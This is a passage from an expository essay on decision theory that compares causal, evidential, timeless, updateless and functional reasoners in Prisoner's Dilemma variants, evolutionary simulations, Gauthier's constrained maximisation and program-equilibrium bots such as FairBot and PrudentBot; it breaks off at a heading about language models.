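In both cases her group should cooperate if s is above 0.2 and defect if it is below. A group with a 10 percent share will therefore defect and average 5.5, while the other 90 percent cooperate and average 4.5. These are the same scores that causal reasoners and TDT users would get with those shares, although everyone here is a logical reasoner. So any separate small group could have the advantage that causal reasoners have when they are rare.

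The two cases differ when the minority is larger. With a 60/40 split, two groups of logical reasoners both cooperate and everyone gets 5. If the 40 percent are causal reasoners, they defect and get 4, while the TDT users get 3. The causal reasoners do better than the TDT users, but worse than a group of logical reasoners of the same size would have done.

Dai's main answer was to reverse the proportions. If most people are causal reasoners and a few use UDT, the causal reasoners still defect, and the UDT users gain nothing from being a small group. With 90 percent causal reasoners, everyone gets 1. So a UDT minority can't gain at the expense of a causal majority the way a causal minority can at the expense of a UDT majority. Dai concluded that CDT seemed more stable in an evolutionary sense, which concerns how procedures reproduce.

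This is a good objection to the claim that only group size matters, but it doesn't show that a causal reasoner does well for himself. CDT stays the majority theory because nobody, including him, can get more than 1. Someone answering Dai pointed out that UDT users could always behave like causal reasoners if they wanted to avoid falling behind. They cooperate because they want a high payoff, and 4.5 is more than 1 even if a few people get 5.5. If falling behind did a UDT user harm later, such as losing resources to those ahead, she would have to include that harm in her payoffs, and she might then defect.

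Another suggestion was that members of the large group do worse because they care about one another. On this view, each does as well as she can for her whole group, and people who care about fewer others do better in the game. Dai thought this misdescribed TDT users. A TDT user would happily exploit another if she could do so without any bad consequences for herself, and she cooperates because her own payoff depends on it.

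### Dividing a population of identical reasoners

If small groups have an advantage, logical reasoners might be able to form one just by noticing some difference among themselves. One reply to Dai described a population of only UDT users, 99 percent in blue rooms and 1 percent in red rooms. Those in red rooms might reason that they are a small group and can safely defect against everyone else.

Whether they should depends on when they choose. Suppose each person chooses a policy for both colours before she learns which room she is in. If everyone cooperates, she expects 5. If only those in red rooms defect, she has a 1 percent chance of getting 5.95 and a 99 percent chance of getting 4.95, so she expects 4.96. She therefore decides to cooperate in either room, and a true updateless reasoner will stick to this when she finds that her room is red. But if she has known from the start that her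 room is red, and assumes that those in blue rooms will cooperate, she compares 5.95 with 5 and defects.

*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a similar problem. A thousand identical agents can each pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, and volunteers never get anything. The agents are deterministic and have the same information, so either they all volunteer and lose $1 each, or none do and they get nothing. They therefore don't volunteer.

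Now suppose each agent has a serial number. If they choose a policy before taking their own numbers into account, they can choose one under which, say, only number 1 volunteers. This policy is worth almost $999,000 on average to an agent who doesn't yet know her number. A thousand policies of this kind are equally good, and FDT as published doesn't settle which one they should all pick. FDT can also be formulated so that an agent chooses a single act given what she has observed. loops thinks that such agents would probably treat their decisions as independent, because their numbers differ, and that none of them would volunteer.

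If that is right, the act-by-act version of FDT also has a problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Numbered badges would be enough to break the link between otherwise identical players, and they would all defect. The policy version avoids this, so we need to know which version a logical reasoner uses before we can say how many players in a tournament count as her own kind.

### Games in which everyone wants the same thing

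A 2026 comment on Dai's 2009 game offered a new explanation of the trouble. Later formal versions of UDT had all addressed games of pure coordination, which the Prisoner's Dilemma is not. In a game of pure coordination, every player assigns the same utility to each outcome, and the only difficulty is getting them to act together.

One formal version the comment listed is in cousin_it's *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014). An extensive-form game is a tree of possible moves, including chance moves. The model has a single player, who picks the strategy with the highest expected utility for the whole tree but may be unable to tell some points in it apart. The model treats several people with the same goal as this one player acting at different points.

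A standard example is the absent-minded driver. He wants to leave a road at the second of two exits, but the exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is greatest when p is two thirds. The driver at the first exit and the driver at the second want the same thing, so neither has a reason to depart from this plan.

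Regan showed that the same is true when different people with one goal make the decisions. A causal reasoner who knows that the others are following the best joint plan therefore has no reason to depart from it, and he would share the loss if he did.

The guarantee doesn't hold in Dai's game, where the players want different things. The argument that TDT users should cooperate there relies on a link between their choices that the single-player model doesn't provide. Dai's game counts against the assumption that a theory which performs well in coordination games will also perform well when people's interests conflict. It isn't a counterexample to the model, which doesn't cover such cases.

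We could try to turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game by having people choose before they know which player they will be. Each would then care about the average of the two payoffs, which amounts to Oesterheld's equal weighting, and everyone would agree that both should cooperate. Alice and her neighbours might accept this as a reason to cooperate, since they are all in the same position. But Bob already knows who he is and that his neighbours will cooperate, so he has no reason to prefer the average to his own payoff.

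## Which procedures survive in a mixed population

Bob has no reason to give up CDT. Whether people like Bob will become more common is a separate question, and the answer depends on how procedures spread. The usual rule is that agents with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves, which may be children, pupils or imitators. A type is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone belongs to it, any rare newcomer of another type earns less on average than the residents. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973.

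A type spreads when its members earn more than the others in the same population, whether everyone earns a lot or a little. This differs from asking whether an agent did as well as she could. In Dai's anonymous population, causal reasoners would multiply until only 20 percent of people used TDT, at which point nobody would cooperate and everyone would get 1. Each causal reasoner along the way would have made the best move open to him, but his successors would end up with far less than he had.

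### Three players and their children

Dai's players couldn't tell who used which theory. If they could, TDT users would cooperate only with one another, which would protect them completely in a two-player game. A 2011 puzzle, which *Decision Theory Paradox Answer Key* works through, shows that this doesn't protect them in a three-player game.

An organiser repeatedly picks three agents at random from a large population and lets them read one another's programs. Each then privately cooperates or defects. Cooperating gives each of the other two players 3 children and the cooperator none. Defecting gives the defector 2 children and the others none. Children use their parent's procedure, and the parents leave the population. Every agent cares only about how many children she has.

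Some agents defect whatever happens, as a causal reasoner would. A TDT user's choice depends on how many of the other two also use TDT, since they will choose as she does:

- If neither does, cooperating gets her 0 children and defecting gets her 2, so she defects.
- If one does, cooperating gets her 3 and defecting gets her 2, so she cooperates.
- If both do, cooperating gets her 6 and defecting gets her 2, so she cooperates.

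The trouble comes from trios with two TDT users and one defector. The TDT users can't help each other without also helping him, so they get 3 children each and he gets 8.

To find where this leads, call the gift b and the defector's gain d, with b larger than d, and let t be the share of the population that uses TDT. A TDT user gets b from each partner who also uses TDT, or d if neither does, for an average of 2bt + d(1 − t)². A defector always gets d, and gets 2b more if both partners use TDT, for an average of d + 2bt². Subtracting the second from the first gives the TDT user's lead:

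t × [2(b − d) − (2b − d)t].

The lead is positive when t is small and negative when t is large, so whichever type is too common shrinks as a share of the population. The population settles where the bracket is zero, at t = 2(b − d)/(2b − d), or 2(b − d)/d TDT users per defector.

With b = 3 and d = 2, the ratio is 1:1 and everyone averages 3.5 children, compared with 6 in a population of TDT users alone. With b = 201 and d = 200, the ratio is 1:100 and everyone averages about 200 children, compared with 402 for TDT users alone.

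A cruder type does better than both. Own-type cooperators, which the puzzle's author called CliqueBots, cooperate only if both other players are own-type cooperators too. If they make up a share z of the population, the averages with the original numbers are 2 + 6t² for defectors, 2 + 2t + 2t² for TDT users and 2 + 4z² + 6t² for own-type cooperators. Some examples:

| Defectors / TDT users / own-type cooperators | Defector's children | TDT user's children | Own-type cooperator's children |
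|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 25% / 5% | 2.38 | 2.63 | 2.39 |
| one third each | 2.67 | 2.89 | 3.11 |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 2.06 | 2.22 | 4.62 |

Own-type cooperators always have more children than defectors, because they exploit a pair of TDT users just as defectors do and also help one another. When they are rare, they can have fewer children than TDT users, as in the first row. But their numbers keep growing relative to the defectors', and once the defectors are gone, they have more children than TDT users whatever the mix of the two. They eventually make up the whole population, with 6 children each. A lone defector among them has 2 children, compared with 8 among TDT users.

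### What the TDT users were trying to do

The puzzle's author called the set-up a sleight of hand in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*. The TDT users wanted as many children of their own as possible, but we judged them by their share of the population many generations later. When two of them meet a defector, cooperating gains each of them one child and him six. An agent who cares only about her own children has no reason to mind his gain, but one who cares about her distant descendants does, because they will have to live among his. The second agent would cooperate only when both of the others used TDT. A population of agents like her would drive out the defectors and compete on at least equal terms with the own-type cooperators.

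The author added that agents who expect the game to end soon, or who care much less about later generations, may still help the defector. The puzzle also depends on the prize being children. If the prize didn't affect who plays later, helping the defector would be the best choice in the long run too.

This seems a sound defence of TDT as a theory of rational choice. A procedure takes the agent's goals as given, so it doesn't count against TDT that its users failed at something they weren't trying to do. But the defence denies that survival measures rationality, so someone who relies on it can't also cite a population that logical reasoners have taken over as evidence for TDT.

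A commenter on the answer key raised a subtler problem, which the author conceded. The partners a TDT user meets depend on what earlier TDT users did. Suppose she doesn't know which generation she belongs to and sees her rule as the output of a procedure shared by every generation. If the rule is to help whenever one other player uses TDT, she can expect to live in the half-and-half population and have about 3.5 children. If the rule is to help only when both other players use TDT, she can expect to live among TDT users and have nearly 6. The stricter rule is then better even for someone who cares only about having children of her own. But a TDT user who treats the makeup of her trio as fixed still compares 3 with 2 and helps.

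### No procedure is best in every field

Own-type cooperators also give a short proof that no procedure does best against every mix of opponents. The proof uses the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs and two types, A and B, each of which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

1. In a field made up of type A, a newcomer of type A gets 5 a game. Any other newcomer meets nothing but defection and gets at most 1.
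2. So a procedure that does best in this field must be type A.
3. By the same argument, a procedure that does best in a field of type B must be type B.
4. No procedure is a copy of both.

In some populations, no procedure is best. For example, an opponent might look for the largest number written in your program and be more likely to cooperate the larger that number is. However large your number is, a program with a larger one would do better.

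Defenders of logical theories can call these populations unfair, since the opponents respond to how a program is written. *How can we compare decision theories?* describes a parallel result for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that avoids this objection, because the opponents respond only to moves. One possible opponent always defects, and another, called Grim, cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game. You have to make your first move before you can tell which you are facing. If you cooperate first against the opponent who always defects, you lose a point. If you defect first against Grim, you get 6 and then at most 1 a round, for a total of at most n + 5 over n rounds. Cooperating with Grim until the last round and then defecting would have got you 5n + 1, which is more in any game of at least two rounds. So no strategy is best against both opponents.

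The proofs allow one procedure to be better than another on average, but the average depends on how likely each field is. The same essay suggests that we should care about the problems we are likely to face, and leaves open whether anyone has a good way to make that precise.

### Topper's simulations

People who run computer simulations avoid the question by choosing particular populations. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) hoped simulations would settle the argument between FDT and CDT better than philosophy had.

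The main simulation was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents scored 7 points each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, 10 for defecting alone and 1 for cooperating alone. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who represented causal reasoners. In each generation, the agents met in random pairs 100 times. Then 1 percent reproduced and 1 percent died, with higher scorers more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. A further 0.1 percent switched to a random type.

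Before each game, both players received a signal of the other's type, which was right 90 percent of the time. FDT agents cooperated if the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation this produced the following average payoffs:

| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
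| Defector | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT agents did slightly worse than defectors against the other two types, because they sometimes cooperated by mistake, but they did much better against each other. Over the generations they came to dominate the population. When the signal was 60 percent accurate or less, FDT agents never found it worthwhile to cooperate, and they spread no faster than causal reasoners. They began to win at around 65 percent accuracy.

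Topper concluded that CDT is vulnerable to invasion and FDT isn't. The evidence for the first claim is a run in which FDT agents took over even though causal reasoners started far ahead. But when Topper turned off the random switching, the ratio of causal reasoners to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one. A small group of FDT agents might make no progress without it. Suppose they are 10 percent of the population, there are only two types, and the signal is 90 percent accurate. An opponent who looks like an FDT agent is then equally likely to be either type. Cooperating with such an opponent is worth 3.7 on average and defecting is worth 4, so the FDT agents defect and score the same as everyone else. Random switching still raises their numbers, because it pushes every type towards an equal share. FDT agents can only spread through higher payoffs once there are enough of them for cooperating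 to score better than defecting.

The second claim depends on a simplification that Topper acknowledged. An FDT agent in the simulation defects whenever the signal reads "defector", even if the whole population uses FDT and the signal must therefore be wrong. Topper wanted a better model in which agents act on their beliefs, but this would make FDT easier to invade. In a population of FDT agents and causal reasoners, with the payoffs and error rates in the table, FDT agents who make up a share q average 1 + 6q a game by cooperating with everyone and 3.85 + 2.85q by following the signal. Cooperating with everyone is better when q is above about 0.9. A few causal reasoners in such a population would get almost 10 a game while the FDT agents got almost 7, and the causal reasoners would multiply until they made up roughly a tenth of the population. Topper's FDT agents keep them out by defecting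 on a "defector" signal even when FDT recommends cooperating.

In a second simulation, agents faced the transparent Newcomb problem with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99 percent of the time. FDT agents averaged 9,910 and causal reasoners 1,100, and FDT took over quickly even when everyone began as a causal reasoner. An agent's payoff here doesn't depend on the rest of the population, so the result restates the familiar comparison of winnings as a population count.

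In the third game, everyone guessed a number from 0 to 100, trying to come as close as possible to two thirds of the average. Topper began with equal numbers of FDT agents, causal reasoners and agents who guessed at random. FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right, and causal reasoners guessed 23.68. The population settled at about 78 percent FDT agents and 22 percent causal reasoners. But Topper had programmed the causal reasoners to ignore one another when estimating the average, and conceded that this was shallow. Causal reasoners can predict one another's guesses, and if Topper's had done so, both groups would have guessed 20 and tied.

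Topper also left out EDT, citing its problems and unpopularity. EDT agents, like FDT agents, cooperate with their own kind, so the Prisoner's Dilemma simulation gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

### When like meets like

Cooperators can also survive without recognising one another, if they meet often enough. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, worked out how often that must be. In their model, agents have different preferences and cannot see each other's. Each agent makes the choice that best satisfies her own preferences given how the others behave, and the payoffs determine which preferences spread.

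One family of types combines self-interest with the question "what if everyone did this?" Write π(x, y) for the payoff to someone who does x when the other player does y. An agent with *degree of morality* κ, a number from 0 to 1, maximises

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

An agent with κ = 0 cares only about her own payoff, while one with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everybody did it, a standard that Alger and Weibull trace to Kant.

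The *index of assortativity*, σ, describes how people are matched. It is the chance that a newcomer's partner is of the same type when newcomers of that type are very rare. It is zero if people meet entirely at random, and one half for siblings who each copy the values of one parent, picked at random.

Their main result is that the stable degree of morality equals σ. Suppose the residents do x and a few newcomers do y. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so newcomers earn (1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y) on average. Residents with κ = σ choose their behaviour to maximise this same quantity, so x is already the best choice and no newcomer can earn more. The proof requires the residents to have a single best choice, and newcomers who behave just like the residents can still survive alongside them.

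With the usual payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a rare cooperator among defectors averages 5σ while the defectors average about 1, so cooperation spreads if σ is above 0.2. In Alger and Weibull's example, the payoffs are 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for defecting alone and 2 for cooperating alone. The stable type always defects if σ is at most one quarter and always cooperates if σ is at least two thirds. Between those values, it cooperates with a probability that rises with σ.

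An evidential reasoner who cared only about her own payoff would maximise the same formula if she thought the other player would copy her with probability κ and do y otherwise. But the degree of morality that survives depends on who meets whom, not on how similarly people think. If types are hidden and people meet at random, that degree is zero. TDT users in such a population decline relative to causal reasoners, even if their choices really are linked. Agents who cooperate only with their own type don't overturn this result, because they can't identify their own type when types are hidden.

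Always asking what would happen if everyone did the same can go badly among people who don't ask that. Alger and Weibull give an example they credit to the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two people each choose one of two actions and get nothing if they choose the same one. If they differ, whoever chose the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. In a certain country everybody chooses the first action, so they all get nothing. A visitor with κ = 1 tosses a coin, since that would be best if everyone did it. She averages 0.5 and her host averages 1. A selfish visitor chooses the second action and gets 1 while the host gets 2, so the locals would rather meet the selfish visitor.

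Economists have continued to extend the approach. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) uses a version for many players, in which an agent imagines that each of the others independently switches to her strategy with probability κ. In the three-player reproduction game, such an agent would compare 6κ children from cooperating with 2 from defecting, so she would cooperate if κ were above one third. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) applies the evolutionary result to players who each do what is best for the others. If players of the same type meet often enough in a symmetric social dilemma, people will come to behave this way without consciously following the Golden Rule.

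*Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) returns to the problem of free riders. Its Kantian players consider whether they would gain if everyone multiplied their contribution to a public good by the same factor, while selfish players choose their best contribution given what the others contribute. The paper compares two formulations of the Kantian test that differ in the reference point from which contributions are scaled. Under one, the selfish players contribute less and earn more. Under the other, a Kantian who meets a selfish player has no reason to move away from the selfish outcome, so the selfish player gains no advantage and the Kantian type is evolutionarily stable. The reference point affects which changes a Kantian will consider because a contribution of zero stays at zero whatever the factor.

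## What changes when others can tell how you decide

When nobody can tell who uses which procedure, agents who cooperate with their own kind fare worse than defectors. In Topper's simulations, a fairly accurate signal of each agent's procedure reversed this. Decades earlier, the philosopher David Gauthier had worked out how well people need to recognise one another for cooperation to benefit them, while trying to give a selfish person a reason to cooperate.

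Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, accepted that it isn't enough to show a selfish person that selfish people do badly as a group. He imagined ten people who can each pay $5 to supply one unit of a good, where each unit is worth $1 to all ten. If everyone pays, each ends up $5 ahead. But whatever the others do, paying costs you $5 and gets you only $1 back. So Gauthier thought he had to show that a selfish person's own way of choosing leaves *that person* worse off. In 1967 he had written that no such argument was possible, but he later decided he was wrong.

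In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that a selfish person who could choose would often do better to be a *constrained maximiser* than a *straightforward maximiser*. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for himself, given what he expects the others to do. A constrained maximiser does her part in a fair joint plan if she expects the others to do theirs, even when she could gain by defecting. If she takes the others to be straightforward maximisers, she behaves like one herself. She may care as little about other people as a straightforward maximiser does.

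### How well people must recognise one another

Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, first supposes that other people treat you the same way whichever disposition you have. With the usual payoffs, a straightforward maximiser gets 6 from each constrained maximiser he meets, while a constrained maximiser gets 5. Both get 1 from each straightforward maximiser, so constraint brings no advantage.

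Gauthier rejected this comparison because constrained maximisers don't cooperate with people they expect to exploit them. If everyone's disposition were visible, a straightforward maximiser would get 1 from everybody, while a constrained maximiser would get 5 from her own kind and 1 from the rest. Constrained maximisers would then do better on average as long as they had some chance of meeting each other.

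Others can judge real people's dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Gauthier called such people *translucent*. To work out when constraint is advantageous among them, we can scale the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is then worth c and mutual defection n. A share r of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one with probability q when they meet.

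1. A constrained maximiser can count on n unless something better or worse happens. She meets one of her own kind and cooperates with probability rp, which gains her c − n. She meets an exploiter and is taken in with probability (1 − r)q, which costs her n. Her expected payoff is n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn.
2. A straightforward maximiser also starts from n. He exploits someone with probability rq, which gains him 1 − n. His expected payoff is n + rq(1 − n).
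3. The first amount is larger than the second when

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/(r(c − n)).

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the losses that exploiters inflict, which matter more when constrained maximisers are rare.

Dividing the usual payoffs by 6 gives c = 5/6 and n = 1/6, and the condition becomes p/q > 1.25 + 0.25(1 − r)/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must be more than 1.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited by a straightforward maximiser. The threshold approaches 1.25 as r nears 1, but is 3.5 when r is 10 percent and 26 when r is 1 percent. If r is one half, p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, constrained maximisers average 2.65 of the original points a game and straightforward maximisers average 1.75.

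In anonymous play, a constrained maximiser is as likely to cooperate with an exploiter as with another constrained maximiser, so p equals q and the ratio is 1. The first term on the right is always greater than 1, because exploiting someone yields more than mutual cooperation. Constraint is therefore never advantageous in anonymous play, however common it is. This agrees with the result in Dai's anonymous population, where the causal reasoners lead by one point.

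Gauthier left out the possibility that a constrained maximiser might mistake another for an exploiter and defect while the other cooperates. Franssen (1994) added this case in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. With the usual payoffs, it makes constraint slightly easier to justify. Suppose each constrained maximiser independently recognises another with probability a, so that p is a². When only one recognises the other, they get 0 and 6, an average of 3, where Gauthier's formula gives them 1 each. Including these cases replaces p with a in the condition, which makes it easier to meet because a is larger than a².

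Franssen also made a more serious objection, that the argument only works for one person entering a population whose members follow fixed rules instead of choosing rationally. Gauthier's formula treats r as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. Suppose p is three times q. Constraint is then the better choice if more than one person in eight is already constrained, and not otherwise. A population of constrained maximisers can therefore sustain itself, but so can a population of straightforward ones, and the argument gives nobody in the second population a reason to change first.

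### Convincing fakes

A straightforward maximiser who could pass for a constrained one would do better than either type. With the usual payoffs, he would average 1 + 5r points a game if constrained maximisers always cooperated with him. A real constrained maximiser averages at most 1 + 4r, even if she always recognises other constrained maximisers and nobody deceives her.

According to Esmaeili, Gauthier first replied that we could assume ideally rational people are transparent, which makes deception impossible. This assumes the problem away and tells us little about real people. The calculation for translucent people is a better reply, since it already allows for fakes. A more convincing fake raises q, but constraint still does better if p/q stays above the threshold.

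Gauthier also argued that people have good reason to become better at detecting insincerity. Someone who neglects this skill may find that constraint isn't to their advantage, but he thought it was irrational to neglect it. Straightforward maximisers have a similar reason to become better at disguise, though, and the argument doesn't show which side would come out ahead. But the gain from disguise is limited. If constrained maximisers always recognise one another, a perfect fake scores at most 1 point a game more than they do, so a disguise isn't worth having if keeping it up loses the faker more than that.

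A reputation for cooperating can also attract bad offers. Gauthier distinguished *broadly compliant* people, who accept any arrangement that is better for them than general non-cooperation, from *narrowly compliant* people, who cooperate only on terms that are close to fair and efficient. Others who recognise a broadly compliant person will offer her only slightly more than she would get without an agreement. Gauthier therefore required constrained maximisers to be narrowly compliant.

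People may also notice that someone has changed his plan without knowing anything about his general disposition. In the model in *Translucent Players* (2014), a player believes that if he switches strategies, the other player will notice with probability α and respond. Suppose he is sure that she means to cooperate but will defect if she notices that he has decided to defect. Cooperating gets him 5. Defecting gets him 6 if she doesn't notice and 1 if she does, which averages 6 − 5α, so he does better to cooperate if α is above 0.2. If he thinks there is only an even chance that she meant to cooperate, α has to be above 0.4.

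A causal reasoner can accept all these calculations, because they require only that other people respond to what they can see of him, not that shared reasoning link his choice to anyone else's. But he will want to defect if he can do so after they have finished looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention when he would benefit from ignoring it. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier held that once it is rational to acquire the disposition, it is also rational to act on it. That is a separate claim and needs its own defence.

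### Programs that read each other's code

Conditional strategies are hard to define for transparent players. If one player resolves to do whatever the other does, and the other resolves to do the opposite, they can't both succeed. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoided some of these difficulties by treating each player as a computer program that can read and run other programs. The question is then which program to write, given the variety of opponents it may meet.

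The game theorist Ken Binmore had already suggested in the 1980s letting programs exchange descriptions of themselves before they play. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes his reason, which was that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently from her, and should be able to exploit their mistakes. Otherwise she is like a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that her play was correct and would have won if her opponents had also played correctly. This is close to the complaint that von Neumann and Morgenstern made in 1944. Binmore himself, however, thought that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational.

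The simplest program that cooperates safely is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. It is the two-player form of the own-type cooperator. A player facing CliqueBot can do no better than to submit CliqueBot too, so two CliqueBots form a *program equilibrium*.

But CliqueBot defects if its opponent's code differs at all from its own. Two versions with the same purpose, written in different programming languages, defect against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but she would have to decide in advance which ones to trust. She could instead have her program run its opponent to see what it does, but if both programs did this, each would run the other, which would run the first again, and neither would finish.

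Barasz and colleagues replace simulation with proof. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, in a standard formal system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. If the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots do. If both cooperate, each is right to do so, and the same seems true if both defect. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It states that whenever the formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for a statement S, it can also prove S.

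1. Let S be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If S has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so S will be true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2, because it follows from FairBot's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
5. So each FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

Slepnev, who devised the Alice and Bob example, was the first to prove this. The argument also works for two FairBots with different code, and even for some that use different formal systems. A practical version would search only proofs up to some length and would still cooperate with itself if that limit were high enough.

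FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gets it 5 when it could have got 6 by defecting. PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

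The second test has to use a slightly stronger formal system. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because no proof exists that the defector will cooperate. To prove that no such proof exists, we have to assume that arithmetic is consistent, which ordinary arithmetic can't prove. PrudentBot therefore uses a system that adds consistency as an assumption, because otherwise it couldn't cooperate even with itself.

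The table gives each program's payoff against four kinds of opponent:

| Program | Exact copy | FairBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| FairBot | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Danielson had noticed a similar difference between Gauthier's constrained maximisers and his own preferred type, the *reciprocal cooperator*. She cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in return and would defect if she defected. Like PrudentBot, she exploits unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues showed that a program of FairBot's general kind needs some such test to both cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator. It can't do both if it considers only how its opponent treats it, and not how its opponent would treat others.

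An unconditional defector can't outscore FairBot or PrudentBot, whereas a causal reasoner always outscores a TDT user who cooperates without knowing whom he faces. In a field of only FairBots, PrudentBots, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, PrudentBot does at least as well as any of them against every opponent. Adding CliqueBots changes this, because only another CliqueBot can score 5 against a CliqueBot. It also matters that each program knows which opponent it faces. The fixed players in Dai's three-player game had read everyone's code but couldn't tell whom they were playing.

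A causal reasoner who has to submit a program has an ordinary reason to submit PrudentBot, since his opponent will read it and respond. But if he *is* the program, and chooses his move after his opponent has read him, he will defect, and an opponent who can prove this will defect too. He then scores 1 because of his own predictable choice, so a defender of logical theories can fairly count that score against him. He will answer that by the time he chose, cooperating could only have lowered his score to 0.

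### When the players see only one number

Programs can rarely read each other completely, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows that they may not need to. In its setup, two people each submit a policy to play for them, and before choosing a move, each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are.

In the simplest version, each player submits a threshold as their policy. The policy cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than its threshold and defects otherwise. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If one player submits 0.5 and the other 0.75, the gap is 0.25, so the first player's policy cooperates 25% of the time and the second player's 50%.

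Suppose both people submit a threshold of 1. The gap is 0 and the random amount is never more than 1, so both policies always cooperate, and each person gets 5 with the usual payoffs. Now suppose one of them lowers her threshold to 0.9 to defect occasionally. Her policy then defects 20 percent of the time, partly because her threshold is lower and partly because the gap is larger. The larger gap also makes her opponent's policy defect 10 percent of the time. She gains 1 point each time her policy defects and loses 5 each time her opponent's does, so on average she gains 0.2, loses 0.5 and ends up with 4.7. Neither person can do better by changing only their own threshold.

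This is a Nash equilibrium in the ordinary sense, so causal reasoners can also reach it. If one person submits a less cooperative policy, the similarity score goes down, and the other person's policy responds to that. The score isn't evidence that two people will happen to think alike.

The number doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both policies always defect, and that is also an equilibrium. So is any pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1, where the policies cooperate only part of the time. In experiments on a more complicated game, pairs of neural networks learned in turn to respond to each other. Networks that began with random settings generally ended up defecting. Those that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies reached partly cooperative equilibria. The outcome also depends on whether the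 measure detects the differences that affect how a policy plays.

### Reasoners who are almost alike

Logical reasoners in a dilemma may have no score or code to read. Their cooperation then depends on whether both choices are outputs of the same procedure. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that this link is too fragile for real agents, who can only approximate what an ideal theory would recommend. Two agents with different amounts of time or computing power will use different shortcuts, so their choices will be outputs of different procedures. If one of them imagines her procedure returning a different output, the other's choice stays the same. Defecting is better for her whatever the other does, so she defects, and the other defects for the same reason.

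The essay compares her with a causal reasoner who thinks that an exact physical copy of him *is* him. He would cooperate with the copy, but not if one of their rooms were painted a slightly different colour. The essay instead recommends an evidential version of updateless decision theory. Approximations of the same theory will tend to give the same answers, so one agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that the other will too. If the evidence is strong enough, both cooperate despite their differences.

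A defender of the standard version might say that the two agents have some chance of using exactly the same approximation. With the usual payoffs, cooperating would be the better choice if this chance were above 20 percent, the same threshold as for TDT users in an anonymous population. According to the essay, there are so many ways to approximate a theory that the chance will be far too small.

Another reply is that the Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough for both agents to work out the ideal answer exactly, even if they have to approximate in harder problems. The essay answers that they would then have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in the same place. This requirement seems too strict, since it is natural to say that two calculators compute the same sum even if they round square roots differently. But without a general rule for which differences matter, a logical reasoner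 can't say how similar another agent has to be.

The same difficulty could arise in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is only a good psychologist and doesn't run anything like your procedure, a logical reasoner might have no more reason to take one box than a causal reasoner. If the predictor works from a model of how you reason, the link between your procedure and the prediction is easier to defend, since the model depends on your procedure. The essay leaves this open. It also concedes that evidential reasoners might fail to cooperate, either because they approximate their theory badly or because they developed from such different starting points that their choices are barely correlated.

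FairBot is less fragile because it needs only a proof of what its opponent will do, and it can find one for many programs that run a different procedure.

### Telling language models that they are alike

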